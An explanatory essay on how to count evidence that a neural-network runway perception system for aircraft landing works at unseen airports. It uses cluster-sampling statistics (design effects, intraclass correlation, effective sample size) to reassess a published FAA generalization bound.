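# Airports as the unit of evidence for claims that runway perception works at unseen airports

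## Runway perception and what it means to claim that it works at a new airport

A vision-based landing system uses a camera on an aircraft to work out where the aircraft is relative to a runway. Airliners usually get that information from satellite navigation such as GPS or from the Instrument Landing System, a pair of radio beams sent up the approach path from the ground. Many small airfields have no radio beams, and satellite signals can be jammed, faked or lost. A camera needs only a visible runway, so developers present it as a backup when the other signals degrade or fail, as in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), a report by the Swiss company Daedalean for the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds a second motive, which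 is that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing.

The software that processes the images is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on example images until the program's answers match the ones that people marked by hand. Nobody writes rules for what a runway looks like, so developers can't tell from the code whether the program will find a runway at an airport that isn't in the examples. They have to infer it from data, which often come from few airports.

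### From image to position

The usual design has three stages, as described in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large open collection of computer-generated runway images. A first network takes the whole camera frame and draws a rectangle around the runway. The software crops the image to that rectangle, and a second network finds the runway's features inside it, typically the four corners and the lines along the edges. A third stage computes the aircraft's position and orientation, together called its pose, from those features, and can do so with ordinary geometry and no learning.

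That geometry runs backwards from the way a camera forms a picture. For any given pose, one can calculate where each runway corner should appear in the image. The software searches for the pose whose calculated corners lie closest to the corners that the second network found. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, state the problem in essentially this form:

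$$\min_{p,\,R}\ \sum_i \left\| y_i - \mathrm{project}(x_i;\, p, R) \right\|^2$$

Here x_i is the real-world location of corner i, y_i is where the network placed that corner in the image, p is the aircraft's position, and R is its orientation. Position and orientation together have six unknowns, and the four corners give eight image coordinates, which are normally enough to determine them.

Errors in an early stage affect the stages after it. The first stage must crop the image tightly around the runway without cutting any of it off, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) treats as essential to finding the corners reliably. A slightly misplaced corner causes a larger error at low altitude, where the calculation becomes sensitive to small errors. Corners can also fall outside the image. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer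 and Klushyn (2026) show a final approach in which the two near corners are out of frame but four of the five runway lines are still visible, so they train their network to find lines as well.

The third stage also needs the runway's corner coordinates, or at least its width, because a single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far away. The system looks these up in a database. If this information and the features are correct, the mathematics holds at every airport. The uncertainty about new airports therefore comes mostly from the two stages that learn from examples.

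### What images from one airport have in common

Daedalean's camera recorded six frames a second, so an approach (one descent towards one runway) lasting about 90 seconds produced some 540 frames. An aircraft flying at 35 metres a second moves about six metres between frames, with the runway still hundreds or thousands of metres ahead, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. Three two-hour flights in Florida yielded about 20,000 frames from more than 40 approaches, 25 of them to a single runway.

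Developers have an incentive to collect data this way because another landing takes only minutes once an aircraft and crew are at an airfield (roughly nine minutes per approach in the Florida flights), while adding another airport requires a trip. Daedalean's full collection had over 200,000 hand-marked real images from 14 airports, about 14,000 per airport. Marking took a trained person some 20 seconds per image, or around 1,100 hours in total.

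Other collections cover more airports with fewer images. Fritsch and colleagues, at Airbus, train on 6,730 images from 230 approaches at 95 airports, or about 30 images per approach and 70 per airport. The Daedalean collection has 30 times as many images as that training set but about a seventh as many airports. Bougacha and colleagues render their images instead of flying. They place a virtual camera at random points on the approach to each runway and produce about 110,000 images of 260 airports.

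In data from real flights, frames are grouped by approach, approaches by runway, and runways by airport. Frames in the same group at any of these levels share causes of error. Within one approach, the light, the weather and the aircraft's path change slowly, so an error in one frame tends to persist into the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, for the runway features they report, this correlation lasted about three seconds on average, or some 18 frames. A 90-second approach would then give perhaps 30 independent observations. But they first subtracted each approach's average error, so their calculation measures only variation around that average. It misses errors that stay constant throughout an approach or recur on every landing at the same runway.

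Many possible causes of error stay much the same from one landing to the next at a given runway. These include the paint and its wear, the asphalt or concrete, the runway's dimensions, trees that hide a corner, the surrounding water, hills or houses, and any parallel runway. The sun's direction is also much the same at a given hour and season. Local terrain and obstacles constrain the path that pilots fly, so the camera views the runway from similar angles each time. During test flights in Florida, Daedalean's system estimated that the aircraft was slightly closer and lower than it really was on an approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, because the database held a slightly wrong width for that runway. The images were fine, and another thousand frames of the same runway would have been processed with the same wrong width.

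However, airports also resemble one another because standards fix the layout of runway markings. Balduzzi and colleagues aimed to have their network locate standardized features so that the system could work on arbitrary runways. Only measurements can show whether the similarities outweigh the differences.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a developer reports that a system finds the runway in 99% of images that were not used to train it. That result could come from any of three tests, which differ in their hold-out level: the developer may have kept out of training individual frames, complete approaches, or everything from certain runways or airports.

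The weakest claim is that runway perception works on new frames of a known approach. It can be tested by training a network on most frames of one recorded landing at Sebastian Municipal, a small airport in Florida, and testing it on the rest. Balduzzi and colleagues built one of their test collections this way, setting aside about 2,000 real images at random, and they warn that some of these may be only a split second of flight away from a training image. A good score shows that the network can interpolate between nearly identical images, which it will not need to do on any future flight.

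A more useful claim is that the system works on new approaches to a known runway. For example, a developer trains it on 25 landings on Sebastian's runway 10, then tests it on a 26th, perhaps under cloud or on a slightly steeper approach. Daedalean's demonstration flight of March 2021 began with four such approaches. This claim might be enough for an operator who flies only between the same two airfields.

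The demonstration flight then continued to Vero Beach, an airport with no images in the training data. Success there would support the strongest claim, that the system works at unseen airports. Anyone who sells such a system to private pilots needs this claim, because customers will choose where they land. Balduzzi and colleagues intend theirs for any active, marked, hard-surface runway in its database, in daylight and good visibility. Engineers call such a list of conditions the operational design domain. When the domain includes hundreds of airports, a claim that covers it is mostly a claim about airports with no images in the training data.

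In an intermediate case, the network is trained on images of one runway at an airport and tested on another, so the dimensions and markings are new but the landscape is familiar. Balduzzi and colleagues kept whole runways out of training for one of their collections. Fritsch and colleagues and Bougacha and colleagues keep out whole airports, and both groups explain that information about the place would otherwise leak from training into the test.

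Several designs try to make the system report when its predictions may be unreliable. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each predicted corner an ellipse that should contain the true corner 95% of the time. The method learns the size of the ellipse from errors on the training data, then corrects it on held-out data that should represent the intended conditions of use. Someone must still show that the held-out data represent new airports. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. They add a separate check that rejects sets of corners that do not fit the known shape of the runway. This will catch some failures, but wrong corners that happen to fit the shape would pass.

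### Errors, samples and bounds

The error rate is the share of images on which the system's output differs from the truth by more than a set tolerance. The evaluator chooses the tolerance and how to count images on which the system gives no answer. For a fully autonomous aircraft, Balduzzi and colleagues class a loss of guidance that another system detects as a minor failure, and wrong guidance that goes undetected as a catastrophic one, so a single rate that combines the two can hide a large difference in severity.

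Developers divide their images into three sets. They train the network on the training set and use the validation set to compare candidate networks and settings during development. Because they keep whichever candidate scores best on the validation set, the error rate measured on it gradually becomes too low. They do not use the test set until the end, so it gives a fair measurement.

Even a fair measurement describes only the images in the test set. The claim is about a larger collection, the target population: all the landings in which someone might rely on the system. A generalization bound connects the two. Write E_meas for the measured error rate and E_new for the rate across the target population. The general form is

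$$P\big(E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{meas}} + \varepsilon(n, \delta)\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new images exceeds the measured rate by at most a margin ε. The small number δ is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the bound fails. The margin depends on δ and on the number of samples, n, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many samples halve it. Some bounds start from the error on the training set and others from the error on a fresh test set, and both kinds depend on n. Bounds based on training error also add an allowance for how flexible the network is, while those based on a fresh test set don't need one.

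Both also assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every sample comes from the population the claim covers. Independent means that, for someone who already knows the population, the error on one sample doesn't help predict the error on another. Balduzzi and colleagues state that all three sets should be independent samples of the conditions in which the system will operate.

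Whether frames are independent draws depends on the population the claim covers. If the claim is only about runway 10 at Sebastian, frames from landings on different days may come close to independent draws from all the possible views of that runway. If the claim is about every airport in Florida, the same frames are not independent, because they all come from the single draw that picked Sebastian, and whatever is peculiar to Sebastian affects every one of them.

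How much information 200,000 well-separated frames from 14 airports provide depends on how strongly errors are correlated within each airport. If the error rate were identical at every airport, the frames would count as 200,000 samples, wherever they came from. If instead all the frames at an airport succeeded or failed together, the roughly 14,000 frames from each airport would carry no more information than one frame, and the collection would have n = 14. The margin of error is proportional to 1/√n, so it would be about 120 times as wide in the second case. A margin of a quarter of a percentage point would grow to 30 points, which is too wide to be useful for landing an aircraft. Real errors fall between these extremes, and statisticians describe where with an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be as informative as the clustered ones.

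When a developer claims that runway perception works at airports that supplied no images, the dispute is over the sample size, n. On one view, n is the number of images, provided that they are drawn properly from the conditions of use. On another, it is the number of airports, because the airport is what changes between the evidence and the claim. On a third, n can't be determined until the developer has said which airports the claim covers and how the sampled ones were chosen.

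## The case for counting images

A developer can estimate how well a runway network will perform by drawing images at random from the landings it will face, labelling them, and averaging the network's errors. The average approaches its true value as the number of images grows, and a standard formula gives the remaining margin of error. The formula does not depend on how the network works, how the developer trained it, or how many airports supplied the training images. With a million test images, the margin is very small.

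Balduzzi and colleagues made this argument in 2021 with numbers from a real runway-perception network. By then Daedalean had written two reports on neural networks with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's counterpart to the FAA. EASA presented the first, from March 2020, as a major step towards "learning assurance", a documented process for showing that software trained on examples will work as intended. Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's chief executive and a co-author of the FAA report, told Aviation Today (2020) that a developer has to show that the data used in the lab represent the randomness of the real world.

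The FAA report describes a system still in its design phase and carries a notice that the report is not FAA policy. AVweb (2022) dates the report's public release to May 2022. EASA's guidance on machine learning uses the Daedalean landing system as a worked example. EASA published the guidance for level 1 systems, which assist a human, in December 2021 and extended it in March 2024 to systems that make decisions under human oversight.

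Others have since looked for different kinds of evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) for the FAA. They consider a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway's centre after touchdown. They argue that studying a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses, and they build structured arguments that link the model's data and accuracy to particular hazards. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a method from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that aims for mathematical guarantees instead of the statistical confidence that the usual bounds offer. In 2025, Valentin, who also worked on the FAA report, and colleagues still called meeting aviation's safety requirements a major challenge.

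### Testing the network or measuring its complexity

A bound that starts from the training error needs no test set, but it must allow for the chance that a flexible network memorised its examples, and modern networks are extremely flexible. Daedalean's runway network averages the outputs of four copies, each with about 2.25 million parameters, which the company trained on roughly 170,000 real images plus computer-generated and altered ones. Classical allowances for memorisation, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, are usually larger than the largest possible error. Statisticians call the resulting bounds vacuous, because a guarantee that the error rate is below 130%, for example, rules nothing out.

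Yet networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples often do well on new images, so the classical allowance overstates the danger. Newer bounds use other properties, such as how far a trained network can be compressed without losing accuracy. These bounds are no longer vacuous, but they remain weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that guaranteed only a little over 5% accuracy for a network that scored 65% on validation images.

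Balduzzi and colleagues recommend bounds from test data, which need few assumptions and work for any model. These bounds require a great many images and don't explain why a network generalizes. They would keep an analysis of the network's complexity as a second check, to spot overly complicated networks. They compare using both to verifying ordinary software by running it and inspecting it. For lack of time, they carried out only the test-based step.

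A bound from test data places no condition on the training images. They could all come from a handful of airports, and the bound would still hold if the test images were a proper sample of future landings. On such a sample, a network that has only memorised its training runways will have a high error. The developer must also keep the test set out of development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a reissue of the second EASA and Daedalean report, warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control this reuse carefully.

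### The bound, step by step

Balduzzi and colleagues apply the bound to the network that takes the cropped runway image as input. The network outputs six numbers: two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's long edges would meet if extended; three are angles that describe how the runway lies in the image; and one locates the threshold, the near end of the runway. It also estimates the uncertainty of each number as a standard deviation.

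The calculation first divides each error by that estimated standard deviation, so an error of 6 pixels with an estimated standard deviation of 10 pixels becomes 0.6. If the network's uncertainty estimates were perfect, these normalized errors would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Next comes an assumption about shape, namely that the normalized errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with some unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The measured errors roughly fit, with departures mostly at the extremes. The average of n independent errors of this kind also follows a normal distribution, centred on μ, with standard deviation σ/√n. The chance that the average lands within a distance ε of μ is then erf(ε√n / (√2·σ)), where erf, the error function, gives areas under the bell curve. Setting that chance equal to 1 − δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the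 bound:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\;\sigma\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Three values go into it. Nobody knows σ in advance, so Balduzzi and colleagues assume that it is below 5, several times what they measured. They set δ at 10⁻⁷/12, because they want twelve inequalities (two for each of the six outputs) to hold together with a combined failure chance of one in ten million. They take n to be one million. The inverse error function then comes to about 4.07, and

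$$\varepsilon = \frac{1.414 \times 5 \times 4.07}{1000} \approx 0.029$$

The true average error thus lies within 0.029 predicted standard deviations of the measured one. Where the network expects a spread of 10 pixels, that is about 0.3 of a pixel. A similar but longer calculation bounds σ itself. The results, all in units of the network's predicted standard deviation, are:

| Output | Measured mean | Range for true mean | Measured standard deviation | Range for true standard deviation |
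|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Threshold | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

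Every standard deviation is below 1, so the network's uncertainty estimates were too large on these images, which is safer than being too small. Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect a test set. They measured the means and standard deviations on their validation images, leaving out one runway with biased errors, and supposed "optimistically" that a million test images had given the same values. Their six validation sets held about 2,000 images each. Even all 12,000 together would give a half-width of 0.26, nine times as wide as a million images would give.

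A company developing a safety-critical instrument could afford to collect a million real images. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that this would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six frames a second, followed by about six weeks of labeling by 20 trained people. Those 46 hours amount to about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each. The Florida flights took about nine minutes per approach, and at that pace a crew would spend nearly 280 hours in the air.

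The average of a million independent errors closely follows a bell curve even when the individual errors don't, so assuming one is less of a weakness than it may look. A developer who distrusts the assumption can instead bound an error rate with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. For n images, it gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) whatever the shape of the errors, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million images and δ at one in ten million, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 0.3 percentage points.

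With the mean and standard deviation, Balduzzi and colleagues can also study the whole system without flying again. They simulate approaches, add random errors of the bounded size to the correct six numbers in every frame, and pass the result through the position calculation and a filter that smooths it over time. In 20 simulated runs of a straight approach and 20 of a curved one, the filter removed most of the noise. But the simulation draws a new error for every frame, which is the kind a filter removes best. The filter would not remove an error that stayed the same throughout the approach.

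### Where independence enters

The step from σ to σ/√n holds only if the errors are independent. In general, the variance of an average of n errors e₁ to eₙ, each with variance σ², is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The covariance of two errors measures how much they tend to rise and fall together. If the errors are independent, every covariance is zero and the second term vanishes. With a million images, that term is the sum of almost a trillion covariances, so even very weak dependence can matter. If the correlation between the errors on two images, averaged over all pairs, were one in a million, the variance of the average would double.

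Balduzzi and colleagues state this condition openly and trace it to the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean. They summarize the report's section on data quality as saying that a data set is complete when it has enough samples, drawn independently from the distribution of the target conditions. The summary requires independent samples but gives no method for discounting frames that are not independent.

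By Balduzzi and colleagues' own estimate, a camera running at 30 frames a second would collect the million images in 9 hours instead of 46, yet the formula would still give 0.029. They rightly note that the faster camera would yield less diversity, but the formula has no term for diversity.

### How long errors last within an approach

If the scene is hard to read, for instance because of glare, the error should persist across neighbouring frames, but if the network is erratic, tiny changes in the image could make the error vary widely from one frame to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues described both possibilities and measured which prevails.

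For an approach of N frames with errors e₁ to e_N and average error ē, they estimate how strongly errors t frames apart go together:

$$\hat c(t) = \frac{1}{N-t}\sum_{i=1}^{N-t}(e_i - \bar e)(e_{i+t} - \bar e), \qquad \hat\rho(t) = \frac{\hat c(t)}{\hat c(0)}$$

The ratio ρ̂(t) starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the gap between frames grows. The integrated autocorrelation time, 1 + 2Σρ̂(t), is the number of consecutive frames equivalent to one independent frame. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, it was 2.7 to 3.5 seconds for the five reported outputs, or roughly one independent frame in every 18.

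Applying this correction to the bound reduces a million frames to about 55,000 and widens the half-width from 0.029 to 0.12. The bound is loose, though, because it allows σ to be as large as 5. If the true standard deviation is close to 0.73, the largest in the table, 55,000 independent images give a half-width of 0.018, well below the published figure. So developers can still count images despite the similarity of neighbouring frames, as long as they divide the number of frames by about 18.

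The figure of 18 has two weaknesses. The less serious is that it comes from approaches the network had trained on, where its errors are likely to be smaller than elsewhere and may fade at a different rate. On one approach outside the training set, to the Swiss airfield of Buochs, the correlation time ranged from 0.6 seconds for one output to 6 seconds for another.

The larger weakness is the subtraction of ē, which removes any constant offset. An approach on which the network is wrong by three standard deviations throughout would give the same correlation time as one with the same fluctuations and no offset. This is reasonable for designing a filter, since Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to know how quickly errors fluctuate, but it makes 18 too small a divisor for counting independent samples.

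Even modest offsets would change the count. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 within an approach, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.3 between approaches. After 30 independent frames, the frame-to-frame part contributes 0.36/30 = 0.012 to the variance of that approach's average, and the offset contributes 0.09, over seven times as much. Longer recordings or a faster camera would shrink only the frame-to-frame part. Another approach on another day would average out offsets from light and weather, but not those from the airport itself. Balduzzi and colleagues saw something similar at Buochs, where errors were slightly more systematic than on randomly chosen images, and they attributed this to the airfield's particular approach path.

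### When images are the right thing to count

The bound is still correct. Suppose a developer lists every landing that the system's future users will make in a year, picks one at random, takes one random frame from it, and repeats this a million times. Busy airports will appear many times, but their frames are still independent because each draw chooses the airport afresh. Anything peculiar to Sebastian Municipal affects the average in proportion to the airport's share of the landings, as it should. For this sample, n is one million, however many airports there are. Even a thousand landings drawn this way, with one frame from each, would be useful, giving a half-width of about 0.13 if the standard deviation is 0.73.

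Real data come closer to this ideal as the number of airports rises and the number of frames from each falls. The rendered images of Bougacha and colleagues have roughly the right layout, with about 420 views per airport from random points on the approach, but how well the 260 airports represent the rest depends on how they were chosen.

Counting images could also be right if errors depended only on conditions that a developer can list, such as distance, angle, weather, sunlight, runway size and type of terrain, rather than on the airport itself. Images from a few airports would then be enough, provided they covered those conditions in the right proportions. Balduzzi and colleagues checked how well their data did this. They divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them, with the gaps mostly in positions too dangerous to fly. They had no runways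 wider than 50 metres and no desert, and they judged the data incomplete.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the runway itself, which would support the idea that one airport is much like another. They blurred a small square of the image, moved it across the whole picture, and recorded how much the computed position changed. At Brno in the Czech Republic, at Buochs and at Valkaria in Florida, the network responded mostly to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. Blurring the runway generally worsened the estimates far more than blurring everything around it. Close to the ground at Buochs, though, the estimates depended less on the corners and more on the surroundings. All three runways had also supplied training images, so the test could not show what the network would do at an unfamiliar runway, where the researchers found larger errors. They caution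 that such methods give no certainty about performance beyond the available data.

Daedalean's crews did not draw landings at random. However many frames they brought back, they had chosen an airport only 14 times.

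## The case for counting airports

Household surveyors collect data much as Daedalean's crews did. Travelling to 2,000 households spread across a country is expensive, so interviewers visit 20 households in each of 100 villages. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so interviewers learn less about the country from the 20th household in a village than they would from the first household in another village. An analyst who treats all 2,000 households as independent will report too small a margin of error.

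Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" for the size of this problem in 1965. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, defines it as the variance of an estimate under the sampling plan used, divided by the variance with the same number of independently drawn units. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With b households per village, the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Kalton and colleagues mention values of ρ from 0.03 to 0.05 as small but not negligible. At 0.05, the design effect with 20 households per village is 1.95, so the 2,000 households have an effective sample size of about 1,026.

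The argument for counting airports uses the same formula, with airports in place of villages. The clusters differ in size, since Daedalean had about 14,000 images per airport.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose that a developer tests a network at K airports with m images from each. The error on image j from airport i has three parts:

$$e_{ij} = \mu + a_i + w_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average error over the whole target population, and a_i is the amount by which airport i's average error differs from μ. This difference includes the effects of a wrong runway width in the database, worn paint, or a tree that hides a corner. The term w_ij covers whatever distinguishes one image from the others taken at the same airport, such as a patch of glare. To keep the algebra simple, we assume that the developer drew the airports at random from the target population and that all the a's and w's are independent.

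Write σ_a² for the variance of the airport part and σ_w² for the variance of the within-airport part. The error on a randomly chosen image then has variance σ² = σ_a² + σ_w², and

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

This is the intraclass correlation, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives as the proportion of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ = 0, the errors on two images from the same airport are no more alike than the errors on two images from different airports, and when ρ = 1, every image from an airport has the same error.

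The average over all Km images contains K different values of a and Km different values of w, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}$$

Extra images per airport shrink only the second term. Replacing σ_a² with ρσ² and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ² turns this into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The sum of covariances in the image-counting argument also reduces to this factor in this case, because each image shares its airport with m − 1 others and has a covariance of ρσ² with each of them.

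Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor and use it for data on workers grouped by state or pupils grouped by school. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) points out that the factor's second term grows with the number of observations per cluster, so ignoring clustering can cause enormous errors when clusters are large, even if every individual correlation is very small. At 14,000 images per airport, a ρ of only 0.00007 is enough to double the variance.

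The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{K}{\rho} \quad \text{as } m \to \infty$$

The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed K/ρ, no matter how many more flights are made at the same airports. It approaches this limit quickly. If ρ is 0.1, nine independent images per airport give half the limit, and 81 give 90% of it.

Medical researchers run into this ceiling when they have to assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works through a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, which aimed to detect a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. If mothers were assigned individually, 385 in each half of the trial would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise.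 But the trial assigned midwifery teams, and the region had only 40, or 20 for each half. The trial is feasible only if the number of teams in each half exceeds 385 multiplied by ρ. Similar trials had found values of ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. At 0.005 the product is about 2, and 22 mothers per team would be enough. At 0.07 it is 27, so with 20 teams in each half the trial could not reliably detect a ten-point rise even if every team recruited thousands of mothers. The smallest rise it could reliably detect would be 12 points.

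The same check works for airports. At ρ = 0.1, a developer would need more than 100,000 airports to match the million independent images in the FAA bound.

### Is the sample size really 14?

People who count airports sometimes go further and treat the effective sample size as roughly K. The formula supports this only when ρ is close to 1. With 200,000 images spread equally over 14 airports, the effective sample size is about 28 at ρ = 0.5, about 140 at ρ = 0.1 and about 1,390 at ρ = 0.01. These values of ρ are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, not measurements of Daedalean's system. At ρ = 0.1, the number of airports understates the effective sample size by a factor of ten, and the number of images overstates it by a factor of more than 1,400.

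The slogan is the better of the two approximations over most of the plausible range, but it is still an approximation. It also hides that ρ depends on what the developer measures. In household surveys, according to Kalton and colleagues, ρ is near zero for age and sex, because most villages have a similar mix, and high for access to a clinic in the village, because either everybody there has it or nobody does. ρ should vary in the same way for a runway system. Passing glare that blurs a corner on one landing in twenty could produce errors with a low ρ. A wrong runway width in the database affects every image of that runway, as it did at Vero Beach, so the resulting errors in estimated distance have a much higher ρ. Each output of the network has its own ρ, so a developer can't use the value for one output for another.

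If a developer claims that a system's error rate stays below a highest tolerable rate, τ, at nearly every airport in the target population, the sample size is exactly K, the number of test airports, because each one either passes or fails. More images from an airport make it clearer whether it passes, and a very small τ may require a great many, but they don't increase the sample size. A regulator is likely to care about this claim, since the average over all airports can look good even when the system is dangerous at one airport in twenty.

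The sample size is also K when the developer doesn't know ρ. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent quantities that lie between fixed limits, and the error rate at an airport is always between 0 and 1. Applied to the 14 airport error rates, with a 5% chance that the bound fails, the inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20/28), or 33 percentage points. With the failure chance of one in ten million used in the FAA report, the margin is 76 points. To count the data as more than 14 observations, a developer has to show that error rates at different airports are close together.

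Collections with fewer images can cover many more airports. Airbus's 6,730 images come from 95 airports. If both collections served as test sets and ρ were 0.1, the Airbus images would have an effective sample size of about 840, compared with 140 for Daedalean's. Daedalean's larger collection would have the larger effective sample size only if ρ were below roughly 0.0024.

### The FAA bound with clustered images

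Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a million independent test images to get their half-width of 0.029 predicted standard deviations. When images are clustered, the effective sample size replaces the million. The table makes this substitution for 200,000 images from 14 airports and keeps the failure probability of 10⁻⁷/12. One column uses their cautious σ of 5, and the other uses 0.73, the largest value they measured.

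| Assumed ρ | Effective number of images | Half-width if σ = 5 | Half-width if σ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 5.4 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 14 | 7.7 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.1 the half-width grows from the published 0.029 to about 2.4. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 10 pixels, its average error could be 24 pixels away from the measured one, a margin too wide to be useful for guidance. Using the smaller σ narrows the interval a lot, as it did when the correction was only for neighbouring frames. Even then, the range for the horizontal position of the vanishing point would run from about −0.07 to 0.64, which includes zero, so the data would not show whether the network has a horizontal bias.

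The table probably makes the bound look better than it is, because the bell-curve assumption is less safe here than it would be with a million independent errors. When most of the variance lies between 14 airports, the average behaves like an average of 14 numbers, and the shape of its distribution depends on how the airport-level errors are distributed. If a few airports are very unusual, large deviations will be far more common than a bell curve predicts. The failure chance in the bound corresponds to about 5.8 standard deviations, and data from 14 airports provide no evidence about how often deviations that large happen.

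Balduzzi and colleagues disclosed that they left out the runway with biased errors. They thought the bias most likely came from a lack of training data, and including the runway would have shifted the glide slopes in their later simulations. If runways and airports are the observations, they removed one of the few they had of how far a new place can lie from the average, although someone who counts images might regard the omission as setting aside part of one validation set. They also note that the nonzero average errors on their validation images came mostly from runways that had supplied no training data, which is a reason to think that ρ is above zero at unseen runways.

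### Airports, approaches and frames

The formula for the design effect treats any two images from the same airport as equally correlated. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, make the same assumption when they prove that a more general formula of Kish's gives a conservative value for the design effect. Camera data don't fit that assumption well, because two frames taken half a second apart have more in common than two frames from landings in March and October.

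A model with three levels is closer to the truth. Let A be the number of approaches per airport and F the number of independent frames per approach, after allowing for the three seconds or so over which neighbouring errors stay correlated. The error now has an airport part, a part that is shared by all frames of one approach (that day's cloud, the sun's angle, the path the pilot flew), and a part that changes from frame to frame. The same reasoning as before gives

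$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{airport}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{approach}}}{KA} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}}{KAF}$$

Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws the developer made at that level. K, the number of airports, appears in all three denominators, so only adding airports reduces all three terms.

Suppose a system's errors have a total variance of 1, of which 0.1 lies between airports, 0.2 between approaches at one airport and 0.7 between frames of one approach. These shares are invented, and they are favourable to counting images, since most of the variance is between frames. With 14 airports, 20 approaches at each and 50 independent frames in each approach, the three levels contribute 0.00714, 0.00071 and 0.00005 to the variance of the mean error. The total is 0.00791, which gives an effective sample size of 1/0.00791, or about 126. The next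 table shows how the effective sample size changes with more data and with other ways of dividing the same amount of flying.

| Airports | Approaches per airport | Independent frames per approach | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 50 | 126 |
| 14 | 20 | 100 | 127 |
| 14 | 40 | 50 | 133 |
| 28 | 20 | 50 | 253 |
| 140 | 2 | 50 | 676 |
| 280 | 1 | 50 | 892 |

Doubling the number of frames adds one effective observation, and doubling the number of approaches adds seven. Even with unlimited approaches, the total could not exceed 140. Doubling the number of airports doubles the number of effective observations. The last two rows have the same 280 approaches and 14,000 frames as the first, but spread over more airports, and they give between five and seven times as many effective observations.

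A flight department will object that 280 airports cost far more than 14, which is true, and it's the reason survey organisations cluster their samples to begin with. The variance formula can take cost into account. If reaching a new airport costs as much as C approaches, the best number of approaches per airport is

$$A^* = \sqrt{C \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{approach}} + \sigma^2_{\text{frame}}/F}{\sigma^2_{\text{airport}}}}$$

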